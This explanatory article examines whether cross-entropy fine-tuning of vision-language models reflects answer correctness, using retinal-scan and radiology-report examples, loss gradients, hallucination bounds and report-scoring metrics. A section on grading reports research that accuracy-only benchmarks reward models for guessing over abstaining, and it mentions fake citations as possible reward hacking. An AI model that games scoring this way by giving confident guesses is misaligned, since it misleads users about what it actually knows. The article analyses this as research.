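# Does cross-entropy capture correctness when vision-language models are fine-tuned for specialised tasks, and what can replace it?

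## What does cross-entropy fine-tuning do to a vision-language model?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. For specialised work, such as writing radiology reports or turning a chart into the code that draws it, developers usually take a pretrained VLM and train it further on examples from the field. Each example pairs an image and a prompt with a reference answer that an expert wrote or that the developers otherwise trust. This further training, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), usually minimises cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probability the model gives to each successive word, or piece of a word, in the reference answer. Users care whether the answer as a whole is right, and a model can have a low cross-entropy but still give wrong answers.

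### The three parts of a VLM

Most VLMs consist of an image encoder, a projector and a language model. The encoder turns the image into a grid of vectors, each a list of numbers that summarises the content of one region. The projector, a small network, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors and the prompt as one sequence and writes the answer. The parts can differ greatly in size. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) connected an encoder of about 400 million parameters to a language model of 743 billion with a projector of only 50 million.

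Holland, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Specialized curricula for training vision language models in retinal image analysis*, built RetinaVLM, a much smaller VLM for eye scans. Its encoder reduces a scan of 192 by 192 pixels to a 6 by 6 grid of vectors with 2,048 numbers each. Its language model is the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which uses 4,096 numbers for a word. The projector, a single linear layer, converts each image vector to that length, and the 36 converted vectors then fill a slot in the prompt.

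Some newer models depart from this plan: Kimi K3's encoder was trained from scratch together with the language model, and a few models have no separate encoder. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) compared such designs at equal total compute and found that the encoder-free models were worse at answering questions about images. In every design trained for the paper, the loss covered only text. The image vectors have no target, so the encoder and projector can improve only through their effect on the probability of words.

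Developers choose which parts to train and which to freeze (leave unchanged). Holland and colleagues trained only the projector. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training only the projector in the first stage, on about 67 billion tokens, and the whole model in later stages. For fine-tuning on a small specialised dataset, many developers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices that correct them. *DS@GT ARC at ImageCLEFmedical 2026* (2026), an entry in a medical captioning competition, describes the common setup as LoRA on the language model with the encoder and projector frozen. In *Weighting What Matters* (2026), Weers, Rueckert and Menten worked with the RetinaVLM data and also trained the projector.

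Evidence is mixed on whether freezing the encoder reduces accuracy. In *From Seeing to Thinking* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model averaged between 68.2% and 68.6% on six benchmarks after three stages of training, whether its encoder was trained in all three stages, two of them or none. Those benchmarks cover mathematics and everyday pictures, which resemble what a general encoder was trained on, but medical scans may not. Google retrained the encoder of its medical VLM on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs so that the encoder could distinguish subtle differences, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025).

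### One training example, step by step

A training example might pair an OCT (optical coherence tomography) scan, which shows the retina in cross-section, with a prompt to describe it and the reference answer "The OCT scan shows no drusen". Drusen are small deposits beneath the retina whose presence distinguishes early age-related macular degeneration from a healthy eye, so the medical meaning of the answer depends on the word "no".

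Software first splits the reference answer into tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads and writes. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word such as "drusen" may become two, say "dr" and "usen". A stop token marks the end of the answer.

The model then receives the image vectors, the prompt and the reference answer in a single pass. At each position it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If z_k is the logit of token k, then

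p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Developers train the model with teacher forcing, which means it predicts each token of the answer from the correct preceding tokens instead of its own. When it predicts "no", for example, the preceding words in its input are "The OCT scan shows", taken from the reference answer, even if the model would have written something else. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) credit the method to Williams and Zipser (1989) in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*. Each position has access only to what comes before it, so the model can predict every token of the answer in one pass without seeing that token first.

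The loss adds up how improbable the model found each correct token:

L = Σ_t −log p(y_t | image, prompt, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here y_t is the token at position t of the reference answer. A token to which the model assigns probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. The example works out as follows, using invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

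| Answer so far, from the reference | Correct next token | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | The | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| The | OCT | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| The OCT | scan | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| The OCT scan | shows | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| The OCT scan shows | no | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| The OCT scan shows no | dr | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| The OCT scan shows no dr | usen | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| The OCT scan shows no drusen | (stop token) | 0.90 | 0.11 |

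The total loss is 2.87, or an average of 0.36 per token, which is the figure training software often reports. Multiplying the eight probabilities gives 0.057, the model's probability of producing exactly this sentence. The total loss is minus the logarithm of that product, so lowering the loss on this example is the same as raising the probability of this exact wording. The prompt's tokens usually don't count towards the loss. Holland and colleagues computed the loss on the answer tokens alone, and the documentation of Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, a widely used training tool, gives this as the default for data that come as prompts with answers.

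### What the gradient pushes

Training lowers the loss by small steps against its gradient, which records how the loss would change with each quantity in the model. At the logits the gradient has a very simple form. For a correct token y, the definition of softmax gives

−log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

The derivative of the cross-entropy loss is p_y − 1 with respect to the correct token's logit and p_k with respect to the logit of any other token k, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) explains that a step against the gradient therefore raises the correct token's logit and lowers all the others.

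Suppose the target token after "The OCT scan shows" is "no", and the model gives "no" a probability of 0.5, "multiple" 0.2 and "small" 0.1, with the remaining 0.2 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is −0.5 for "no", 0.2 for "multiple" and 0.1 for "small". Training therefore pushes the logit for "no" up as strongly as it pushes all the others down combined, and it pushes "multiple", the most likely alternative, down the most. As the probability of "no" approaches 1, the gradient approaches zero.

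Two tokens earlier, the reference has "scan". If the model gave "image" a probability of 0.35 there, training would push "image" down harder than it pushes down "multiple". Yet Weers and colleagues point out that swapping "OCT scan" for "OCT image" is largely inconsequential, while confusing "no drusen" with "multiple drusen" changes the clinical meaning. The gradient depends on the tokens' probabilities but not on their meaning, which is one reason the loss can fail to reflect correctness.

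*A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes cross-entropy fine-tuning as training toward a target that puts all the probability on the observed token, although that token is rarely the only valid one. A large dataset reduces this problem. Sample reports in the preprint of the RetinaVLM study, *Specialized curricula for training vision-language models in retinal image analysis* (2024), open with "In this OCT image there is", "This OCT image shows" and "This OCT shows". Some reports raise the probability of "image" after "this OCT" and others lower it, so across many reports the updates partly cancel. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often experts choose each word in that context. SFT therefore fits the distribution of expert wording, which includes the findings because they are part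 of the wording.

A model computes its logits from its weights, so training can change the logits only by updating the weights that aren't frozen. In RetinaVLM, the gradient passes through the frozen language model and updates only the projector's roughly 8 million weights. Training a projector alone can still change the style of a model's answers. Lee and colleagues trained only a projector, using reference answers whose reasoning section was empty. The frozen language model, which normally reasons at length before answering, largely stopped doing so, and a later round of reinforcement learning had to restore the behaviour. This happened because cross-entropy rewards reproducing whatever the reference answers contain, including unintended features.

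### From probabilities to text

A fine-tuned model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a separate procedure, the decoding rule, picks the tokens that form the report. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks the stop token. Holland and colleagues generated all their reports this way, and *MedVLThinker* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used the same rule to test models on medical questions. Because greedy decoding considers only the next token at each step, it does not always find the most probable complete sentence.

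Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Developers commonly adjust it with a temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax. A temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, while one above 1 spreads it more evenly. Lee and colleagues left the temperature at 1 in their main tests but restricted each draw to the most probable tokens that together hold 95% of the probability.

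In the eye-scan example, greedy decoding always writes "no" after "The OCT scan shows", because no other token has a probability near 0.5. Plain sampling writes something else half the time. The weights are the same in both cases, and so is the loss, because it is computed from the probability of each reference token, without any decoding. After deployment, the model no longer has the correct preceding words. Each token it writes, right or wrong, becomes part of the input for the next one.

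### Why this loss is the default

Hugging Face describes supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as the simplest and most common way to adapt a language model to a dataset, and its tool applies the same token-level cross-entropy loss to vision-language models as to text-only models. SFT is common partly because it is convenient. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out that it uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, so the software already exists.

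A stronger reason for using cross-entropy is that it is differentiable. A tiny change in the weights produces a tiny change in the loss, and the gradient shows how to adjust the weights to reduce it. A right-or-wrong verdict on a finished report doesn't change smoothly in this way. Under greedy decoding, most small changes in the weights leave the text unchanged, but occasionally one changes a word, which may flip the verdict. Training on such verdicts requires other methods, chiefly reinforcement learning, which samples whole answers and scores them.

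Cross-entropy also gives a training signal at every token. A 200-token report provides 200 signals, while a single score for the whole report provides one. Huang and colleagues call this signal dense and say it lets a model learn medical terminology and answer formats quickly.

Cross-entropy fine-tuning needs only reference answers. For the advanced stage of RetinaVLM's training, two ophthalmologists wrote reports on 330 scans, and a language model turned those reports into 71,165 question-answer pairs. Nobody had to devise a rule for scoring new reports, which is hard to do in medicine.

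Theory also offers some support. Yang and colleagues proved that, for an idealised kind of transformer (the architecture behind nearly all language models), a learner that fits every step of the reference answers needs close to the fewest examples possible for any method using the same data. Their theorem assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces every reference token, and it ignores the difficulty of finding that setting. It also measures error by counting wrong tokens instead of using cross-entropy. Fine-tuning on a few hundred reports by doctors who phrase things differently is far from meeting those conditions.

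### When is the whole answer right?

Task-level correctness means that the complete output is right by the task's own standard, whatever its wording.

A diagnosis is correct when it agrees with the medical facts. Holland and colleagues had models write a report on each scan that ended with one of six disease stages, then compared that stage with the one ophthalmologists had assigned. A well-phrased report with the wrong stage counted as an error. On a scale where 1 is perfect, RetinaVLM scored 0.63 and junior ophthalmologists scored 0.78.

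The correctness of a bounding box depends on its position. Many VLMs locate an object by writing the box's coordinates as ordinary text. *GranViT* (2025) gives the example [415, 39, 629, 390] for a woman in a black shirt. Changing only the first number to 416 leaves the region practically the same, while changing it to 15 adds a wide strip of the picture beside her.

Whether a program redraws a chart correctly depends on what happens when it runs. Two programs with almost no lines in common can draw identical charts, and a copy of the reference program with one bracket missing may draw nothing.

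## Why can a model with a low loss still give wrong answers?

Under ideal conditions, a model trained with cross-entropy would give answers as reliable as the reference answers. Real fine-tuning departs from those conditions in several ways, each of which can leave a model with a low loss and wrong answers.

### The case for cross-entropy

A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts under which forecasters get the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. Cross-entropy is such a rule. Take one image and prompt, and let P(a) be the probability that an expert would write answer a, and Q(a) the probability the model gives that answer. The total loss on an answer is −log Q(a), so the expected loss is

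−Σ_a P(a) log Q(a) = −Σ_a P(a) log P(a) + Σ_a P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a))

The first term on the right is the entropy of the experts' answers, which measures how much they vary. Training cannot change it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the experts'. It is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise, so the expected loss is lowest when the model matches the experts exactly.

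Suppose 80% of experts would write "no drusen" for scans that look alike, and 20% would write "multiple drusen". The expected loss at the word "no" or "multiple" is 0.50 if the model gives "no" a probability of 0.8. It rises to 0.59 if the model is underconfident and gives 0.6, and to 0.64 if it is overconfident and gives 0.95. Greedy decoding picks "no" in all three cases, so all three models would get the same right-or-wrong score.

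A flexible enough model trained to the minimum loss on unlimited examples would therefore learn P. If every reference answer is right, P contains no wrong answers, so the model would write none.

When experts disagree, the decoding rule can also produce a wrong answer, even if the model has learned the right probabilities. Suppose 30% of experts write "no drusen", 30% write "drusen absent" and 40% write "multiple drusen", and the model matches these frequencies. Most of the experts think the eye has no drusen, but greedy decoding starts with "multiple", the most probable first word. Adding up the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning would give the majority's answer.

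Cross-entropy also can't correct a consistent mistake in the reference answers. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. If a model only reproduced the training frequencies, the correct solution would get 50% of the probability divided between it and all the wrong solutions the error generator could produce. With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at the four model sizes tested. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the false solutions being slightly shorter. The result is not universal, because models somewhat favoured the correct solutions over one false rule of a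 different design. But if an annotator regularly mistook some other deposit for drusen, fine-tuning would probably teach the model the same mistake.

### Two models and one sentence

Two invented models show how a model with a lower loss can give a worse answer. The reference is "The OCT scan shows no drusen", and for simplicity each word is one token and there is no stop token. After "shows", Model A assigns a probability of 0.4 to "no" and 0.6 to "multiple".

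| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each word except "no" | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Probability of "no" | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total loss | 5 × 0.105 + 0.916 = 1.44 | 5 × 0.357 + 0.105 = 1.89 |
| Mean loss per word | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Greedy output | The OCT scan shows multiple drusen | The OCT scan shows no drusen |

Model A has the lower loss because it better predicts the five words that any report on this scan might contain. This is consistent with the proper-scoring argument, which establishes only that the true probabilities have the lowest expected loss. If two models' probabilities both differ from the true ones, the model with the lower loss is not necessarily right more often.

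Further training could correct model A. The gradient on the logit of the correct word is −0.6 at "no" and −0.1 at each of the other words, so the training signal is already strongest at the word that needs correcting. If the model could raise the probability of "no" to 0.9, its mean loss would fall to 0.11. Whether it can depends on the training data and on how much of the scan's detail the encoder preserves. The example is most worrying when a developer saves several versions of a model during training and keeps the one with the lowest loss on held-out data, because that developer would keep A.

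### Few words decide the answer

Cross-entropy gives every token equal weight, but only a few tokens decide whether a report is right. *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes chest X-ray reports as dominated by template phrases such as "the lungs are clear", which are easy to predict from the surrounding words. Mentions of disease make up a small fraction of each report. The stop token is also decisive, although it occurs only once, because a model that fails to stop may add findings that the image does not support.

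Wu and colleagues argue that the template tokens dominate the gradient. Their dominance comes from their number, because each one has little effect once the model has learned it. A template token with a probability of 0.98 contributes a gradient of only −0.02 on its own logit, while a "no" with a probability of 0.4 contributes −0.6, as much as thirty such template tokens. A long report can easily contain more than thirty.

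Averaging the loss over all tokens makes errors in the decisive words even harder to see. In a 200-token report, raising the probability of "no" from 0.4 to 0.6 turns a wrong greedy answer into a right one and lowers the mean loss by 0.002. Raising the probability of each of the other 199 tokens from 0.900 to 0.902 lowers it by about as much without changing the text. A flexible enough model with unlimited data would learn to do both. A model with few trainable weights and only a few hundred reports to learn from may make only the easier improvement, which is why some researchers give the important words more weight in the loss.

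### One wording among many

A correct answer can have a high loss if it uses different words from the reference. Suppose experts used three openings equally often, one of them "This OCT shows". A model that gave each a probability of 1/3 would have an average loss of log 3, or 1.10, for the choice of opening, the lowest possible. A model that gave "This OCT shows" a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each would have an average loss of 3.08.

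Both models would write an acceptable opening every time, but their losses differ by 1.98, more than twice model A's loss of 0.92 for getting "no" wrong. When two models differ in style, we may learn little about their findings from the difference in their losses. The loss can also fall quickly at the start of fine-tuning because the model is picking up the experts' phrasing, before it gets any better at reading scans.

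### Numbers and labels as unrelated symbols

Cross-entropy depends on the probability of the reference token and ignores how the remaining probability is distributed. Suppose the left edge of a bounding box is at 415, and the model treats the number as one token. If it gives 415 a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 whether the other 0.5 goes to 416, which is almost right, or to 15, which is far off. When a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, a mistake in the first digit can move the edge by hundreds of pixels and one in the last digit by at most nine, but each digit has the same weight in the loss.

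The same problem arises with disease stages. Weers and colleagues sorted scans into four categories: healthy, early or intermediate disease, late wet disease, and late dry disease. For a healthy eye, the loss is the same whether the model gives most of the remaining probability to early or late disease.

The gradient can push down a near miss like 416 harder than a distant value like 15, because the near miss is often more probable. Many similar examples would correct this, because annotators rarely place an edge on exactly the same pixel, so the model would learn a spread of neighbouring values. A decoding rule could then pick a value in the middle. A small dataset contains too few such examples, and some researchers instead build the distance between answers into the loss.

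### Answers from habit, without the image

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability a model gives the correct token, whether that probability comes from the image or from patterns in the training reports. Suppose 90% of the training scans show no drusen. A model that ignores the image and always gives "no" a probability of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.33 at that word. A model that predicts the word perfectly from the scan has a loss of zero. Averaged over a 200-token report, the difference is only 0.0016 per token.

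With greedy decoding, the first model writes "no drusen" for every patient. It is right 90% of the time and misses everyone who has drusen. A model that minimised cross-entropy would use the image, but doing so reduces the loss only a little when one answer is much more common than the others. A model with limited data or a poor encoder may never learn to use the image.

Teacher forcing also lets the model predict the diagnosis without using the image. When it predicts the disease stage at the end of a training report, its input already includes the findings that the expert wrote. A model that has learned nothing from the scan can still infer intermediate disease from the words "multiple large drusen", so its loss on the diagnosis can be low. After deployment, the model has to generate those earlier findings itself.

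### Errors that build up in the model's own text

This mismatch between the text a model reads in training and the text it reads in use is called exposure bias. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes it as a case of covariate shift, in which inputs in use differ from those in training. Under teacher forcing, the model gets no practice continuing after a mistake.

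In the eye-scan example, model A writes "multiple" where the reference has "no". Training reports that contain "shows multiple drusen" usually go on to describe a diseased eye, so the model is then most likely to diagnose disease. One wrong word can make the rest of the report wrong, and the loss does not measure this because it is never computed on text that follows the model's own mistake.

A model that matched the experts exactly would have no exposure bias, because its text would have the same distribution as theirs. Exposure bias therefore makes existing errors worse but doesn't cause the first one. Researchers also have to separate it from the effect of length, since longer reports are more likely to contain an error even without exposure bias. A model with a 1% chance of error at every token, regardless of earlier tokens, would complete a 200-token report without error only 13% of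 the time.

*DistillLens* (2026) makes this separation with a measure it credits to Arora and colleagues (2022). The measure compares a model with a stronger teacher model. R(l) is the total divergence between their predictions over l tokens when the model continues its own text, and ε(l) is the average divergence per token when it continues the teacher's text. The excess accumulated error is

ExAccErr(l) = (R(l) − l·ε(l)) / (l·ε(l)) × 100%

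If R(l) is 30 and l·ε(l) is 20, the excess is 50%, which is the extra error, relative to l·ε(l), caused by the model reading its own output.

*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) made a similar comparison for a multimodal model trained to copy a larger one, using 1,000 held-out examples with answers of more than 100 tokens. As the answers grew longer, the gap widened between the error accumulated on the model's own text and the error accumulated on the reference text. This shows that the model drifts away from the larger one, but it doesn't measure how many of its answers become wrong.

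*Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) cites experimental evidence that accumulated errors may not matter much for text models. In the paper's own work with audio tokens, however, every metric dropped considerably once the model had to rely on its own output. Its models predict several audio tokens at each step, so at least one is more likely to be wrong. A VLM generates text, so accumulated errors may affect it less, although they have more room to build up in a long report than in a one-word answer.

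### Errors from error-free data

More data would reduce all of these problems, but for some facts no realistic amount is enough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that a language model trained to match the distribution of its data will produce plausible falsehoods even if the data contain none. The argument applies to base models, which have only been pretrained.

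It starts by dividing all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The training data come only from V. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a text sampled from it falls in E. Kalai and colleagues relate this to a second task, which is to judge whether a given text is valid. Half the test cases for that task are valid texts drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors drawn uniformly from E. Any language model can serve as the judge: it accepts a text if its probability for that text is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of cases that it misjudges, then

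err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability that the model and the training distribution give to the accepted texts.

The proof considers the two ways of misjudging a text. Each error that the model wrongly accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test cases, but the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate. If the model wrongly rejects valid texts, then some of the training distribution lies below the threshold. When δ is small, the model places about as much of its own probability below the threshold. At most |V|/|E| of that probability can be on valid texts, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be on errors.

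A birthday that never appears in the training data shows how tight the bound can be. There is one valid date and 364 wrong ones. With no information about the date, a model minimises its expected cross-entropy by giving each date a probability of 1/365. That is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the true one, and is wrong on half its test. The bound then gives an error rate of at least 0.9973, and the actual rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 0.9973.

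Cross-entropy enters the argument through δ, a weak measure of calibration (how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies). If δ is not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all accepted texts by a suitable constant and renormalising lowers the loss, so training that reaches a minimum should leave δ small. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would match the training distribution badly and have a high loss.

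When a base model is asked about facts that follow no pattern, its error rate is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, we'd expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about countries' capitals, which appear many times.

These results apply to some of a fine-tuned VLM's errors better than to others. The general bound allows for prompts, which can include images. The result about facts that appear once assumes that the answers are random and unrelated to the prompt, which is not true of a finding visible in the scan. It is a better fit for information missing from the image, such as a comparison with an earlier scan that the model never received. It is also weak for small datasets, because it subtracts a correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples.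 For the 71,165 question-answer pairs in RetinaVLM's advanced stage, the correction would be 0.38, so the result would be uninformative unless more than 38% of the facts appeared only once.

A second cause that Kalai and colleagues discuss, a model poorly suited to its task, is more relevant to visible findings. In ten attempts to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", partly because it reads tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells words out before it answers, counts letters reliably. An image encoder too coarse to register small drusen would cause a similar problem. When each question has one right and one wrong answer, the model's error rate is at least that of the best classifier that could be made by thresholding its probabilities, whatever its weights.

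The bounds assume that the training data contains no errors and that each arbitrary fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when either assumption fails. The bounds also apply to sampled text, so greedy decoding can do better or worse than they suggest.

Researchers disagree about whether such errors are inevitable. Kalai and colleagues say they are inevitable only for base models, since a system could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise say "I don't know". Their co-author Santosh Vempala says in Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* (2026) that hallucinations are inevitable because models are calibrated to a limited dataset. But later training can make a model less calibrated and can teach it to abstain.

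Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether giving up calibration is enough to prevent false statements. Using Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, they proved that a model which gives any probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, also give some to false ones. More data alone does not remove the problem. Their proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true given the training data. This assumption fails when a model is given a new scan, because the scan makes some unseen reports much more likely to be true than others.

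### Grading that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also argues that these errors survive later training because most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Under this scoring, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining, and one gave partial credit.

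"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero, so a model that is right with probability p expects p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is positive only if p is above t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points, and answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

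In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had four leading models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced wrong answers but also lowered accuracy in all four. For Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, while a score that subtracted a point for each wrong answer rose from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who selected models by accuracy would have rejected the method.

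*Incentives or Ontology?*, a rebuttal from December 2025, argues that models don't guess, because they can only generate text and so don't choose whether to answer. But "I don't know" is also text, and the four models in the 2026 experiment abstained more often when the question stated a higher threshold. The objection therefore applies more to the word "guess" than to the prediction about scores.

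*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that the 2025 analysis names both missing knowledge and the incentive to answer as causes but does not separate them empirically. The 2026 experiment doesn't separate them either, because it changed the prompts and the scoring of finished models without training any.

Cross-entropy fine-tuning teaches a model to abstain about as often as the experts did in the reference answers. If they never wrote "cannot tell from this scan", the model will rarely write it. The loss itself does not favour guessing over abstaining, but replacing it with a right-or-wrong score would introduce an incentive to guess, unless the score treated an abstention differently from a mistake.

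## How is correctness measured, and how far does it part from the loss?

To find out whether a model is right, developers have to let it write its own answers and then score them. A disease stage is easy to score, but a radiology report is hard because it can be worded correctly in many ways.

### Labels and boxes

Exact match gives an answer one point if it is identical to the reference and none otherwise. It suits questions with a short list of possible answers, such as the six disease stages in the RetinaVLM study. It fails on free text because it marks "drusen absent" wrong when the reference is "no drusen". It also gives no credit for an answer that is almost correct.

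For bounding boxes, the usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. The reference box [415, 39, 629, 390] is 214 pixels wide and 351 high, so it covers 75,114 pixels. If the model writes 416 instead of 415 for the left edge, its box lies inside the reference box and covers 74,763 pixels, so the IoU is 74,763/75,114, or 0.995. If it writes 15, its box contains the reference box and covers 215,514 pixels, so the IoU falls to 0.35.

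*Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025) measures accuracy with mAP@0.5 (mean average precision), which counts a box as correct if its IoU with a reference box exceeds 0.5, so 416 would pass and 15 would fail. But IoU is 0 for every pair of boxes that do not overlap, however far apart they are, and it does not measure whether the model named the object correctly.

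### Overlap in wording

BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures what share of the words and short word sequences in a generated text also occurs in the reference. BLEU-2 uses single words and pairs, and BLEU-4 uses sequences of up to four words. The score is the geometric mean of the shares for each sequence length, multiplied by a penalty if the generated text is shorter than the reference.

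BLEU-2, which scores a sentence by the words and pairs of adjacent words it shares with a reference, can give a false sentence almost three times the score of a true one. Suppose the reference is "the OCT scan shows no drusen" and a model writes "the OCT scan shows multiple drusen". Five of its six words and three of its five pairs match, so it scores √(5/6 × 3/5), or 0.71. Another model writes "no drusen are visible", which is correct. Two of its four words and one of its three pairs match, which gives 0.41, and the brevity penalty lowers that to 0.25.

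ROUGE gives more weight to how much of the reference appears in the generated text. ROUGE-L, the version most common in radiology, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. That series is five words long for the false sentence and two for the true one, so ROUGE-L also scores the false sentence higher.

BERTScore allows for synonyms. It uses a language model to turn each word into a vector that depends on context, pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text, and averages the similarities. The review *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* gives the example of "no pneumothorax seen" and "no evidence of collapsed lung", which mean the same and could score high. It also warns that BERTScore may reward plausible but incorrect statements.

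BERTScores from different papers are rarely comparable. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *RadEval* that researchers compute the score with different language models and that only some rescale the result. This probably explains why Wu and colleagues report BERTScores between 83 and 88, while Gundersen and colleagues report scores between 31 and 62.

### Overlap in clinical content

Several clinical metrics use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the reported findings that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's findings that the model reported):

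F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model reports four findings and two of them are among the five in the reference, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.4 and its F1 is 0.44.

**CheXbert F1** compares the labels of the generated and reference reports. The labels come from CheXbert, a language model that marks which of 14 observations, such as pneumonia or pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), a chest X-ray report mentions as present. "Large left pleural effusion" and "small right pleural effusion" get the same label, so the score misses errors in size and side, as well as any finding outside the list. According to the review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, some researchers use all 14 labels and others only five. They also average the scores differently. A micro-average pools all the labels, so common findings dominate,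 while a macro-average gives each label equal weight.

**RadGraph F1** covers more detail. Software converts each report into a graph whose nodes are clinical terms, such as "effusion" and "left", and whose edges are the relations between them. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes the score as the average of the F1 scores for matching nodes and matching edges. The score therefore drops when a report gives the wrong side or size, but it also drops when a report uses a correct synonym.

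The software also makes mistakes. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* (2026) puts the software's F1 at about 0.73 to 0.82 and concludes that even a faithful report would score well below 1. This applies only when the report is worded differently from the reference. An exact copy would score 1, because the software would make the same mistakes on both texts. Published systems typically score between 0.15 and 0.49.

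**RadCliQ** is a weighted sum of BLEU, BERTScore, a CheXbert similarity and RadGraph F1. Its developers fitted the weights to predict how many errors radiologists would find, so a lower score is better. The combined score is hard to interpret, and it reflects only what its four components measure.

**GREEN** uses a language model with 7 billion parameters to compare the two reports and list the differences. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) gives the formula:

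GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors)

Four matched findings and one significant error give a score of 0.8. Every significant error has the same weight, so missing a collapsed lung lowers the score as much as misjudging the size of an effusion.

**CheXprompt** uses a GPT model to count six types of error: invented findings, missed findings, wrong locations, wrong severities, comparisons with an earlier scan that are absent from the reference, and omitted comparisons. Xu and colleagues list cost, patient privacy and inconsistent output as the drawbacks of GPT-based metrics.

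All these metrics compare the generated report with the radiologist's report, not with the image, so the model loses points if it correctly mentions a finding the radiologist left out. *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026) avoided this problem by having two radiologists grade both the generated and the original reports for 97 studies against the images. Few developers could arrange such a review after every training run.

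### How well the metrics agree with radiologists

Researchers usually test a metric by checking whether it ranks reports as radiologists do. They measure this with Kendall's τ, the share of report pairs that the metric and the radiologists rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.5 means the two rankings match on 75% of the pairs.

In a 2023 study in *Patterns*, Feiyang Yu and colleagues had six radiologists count the errors in 200 chest X-ray reports, four for each of 50 reference reports. This collection, ReXVal, became a standard benchmark. The study also introduced RadCliQ, the metric that agreed best with the radiologists. Harvard Medical School's *How Good Is That AI-Penned Radiology Report?* called the existing scoring systems "good but not great".

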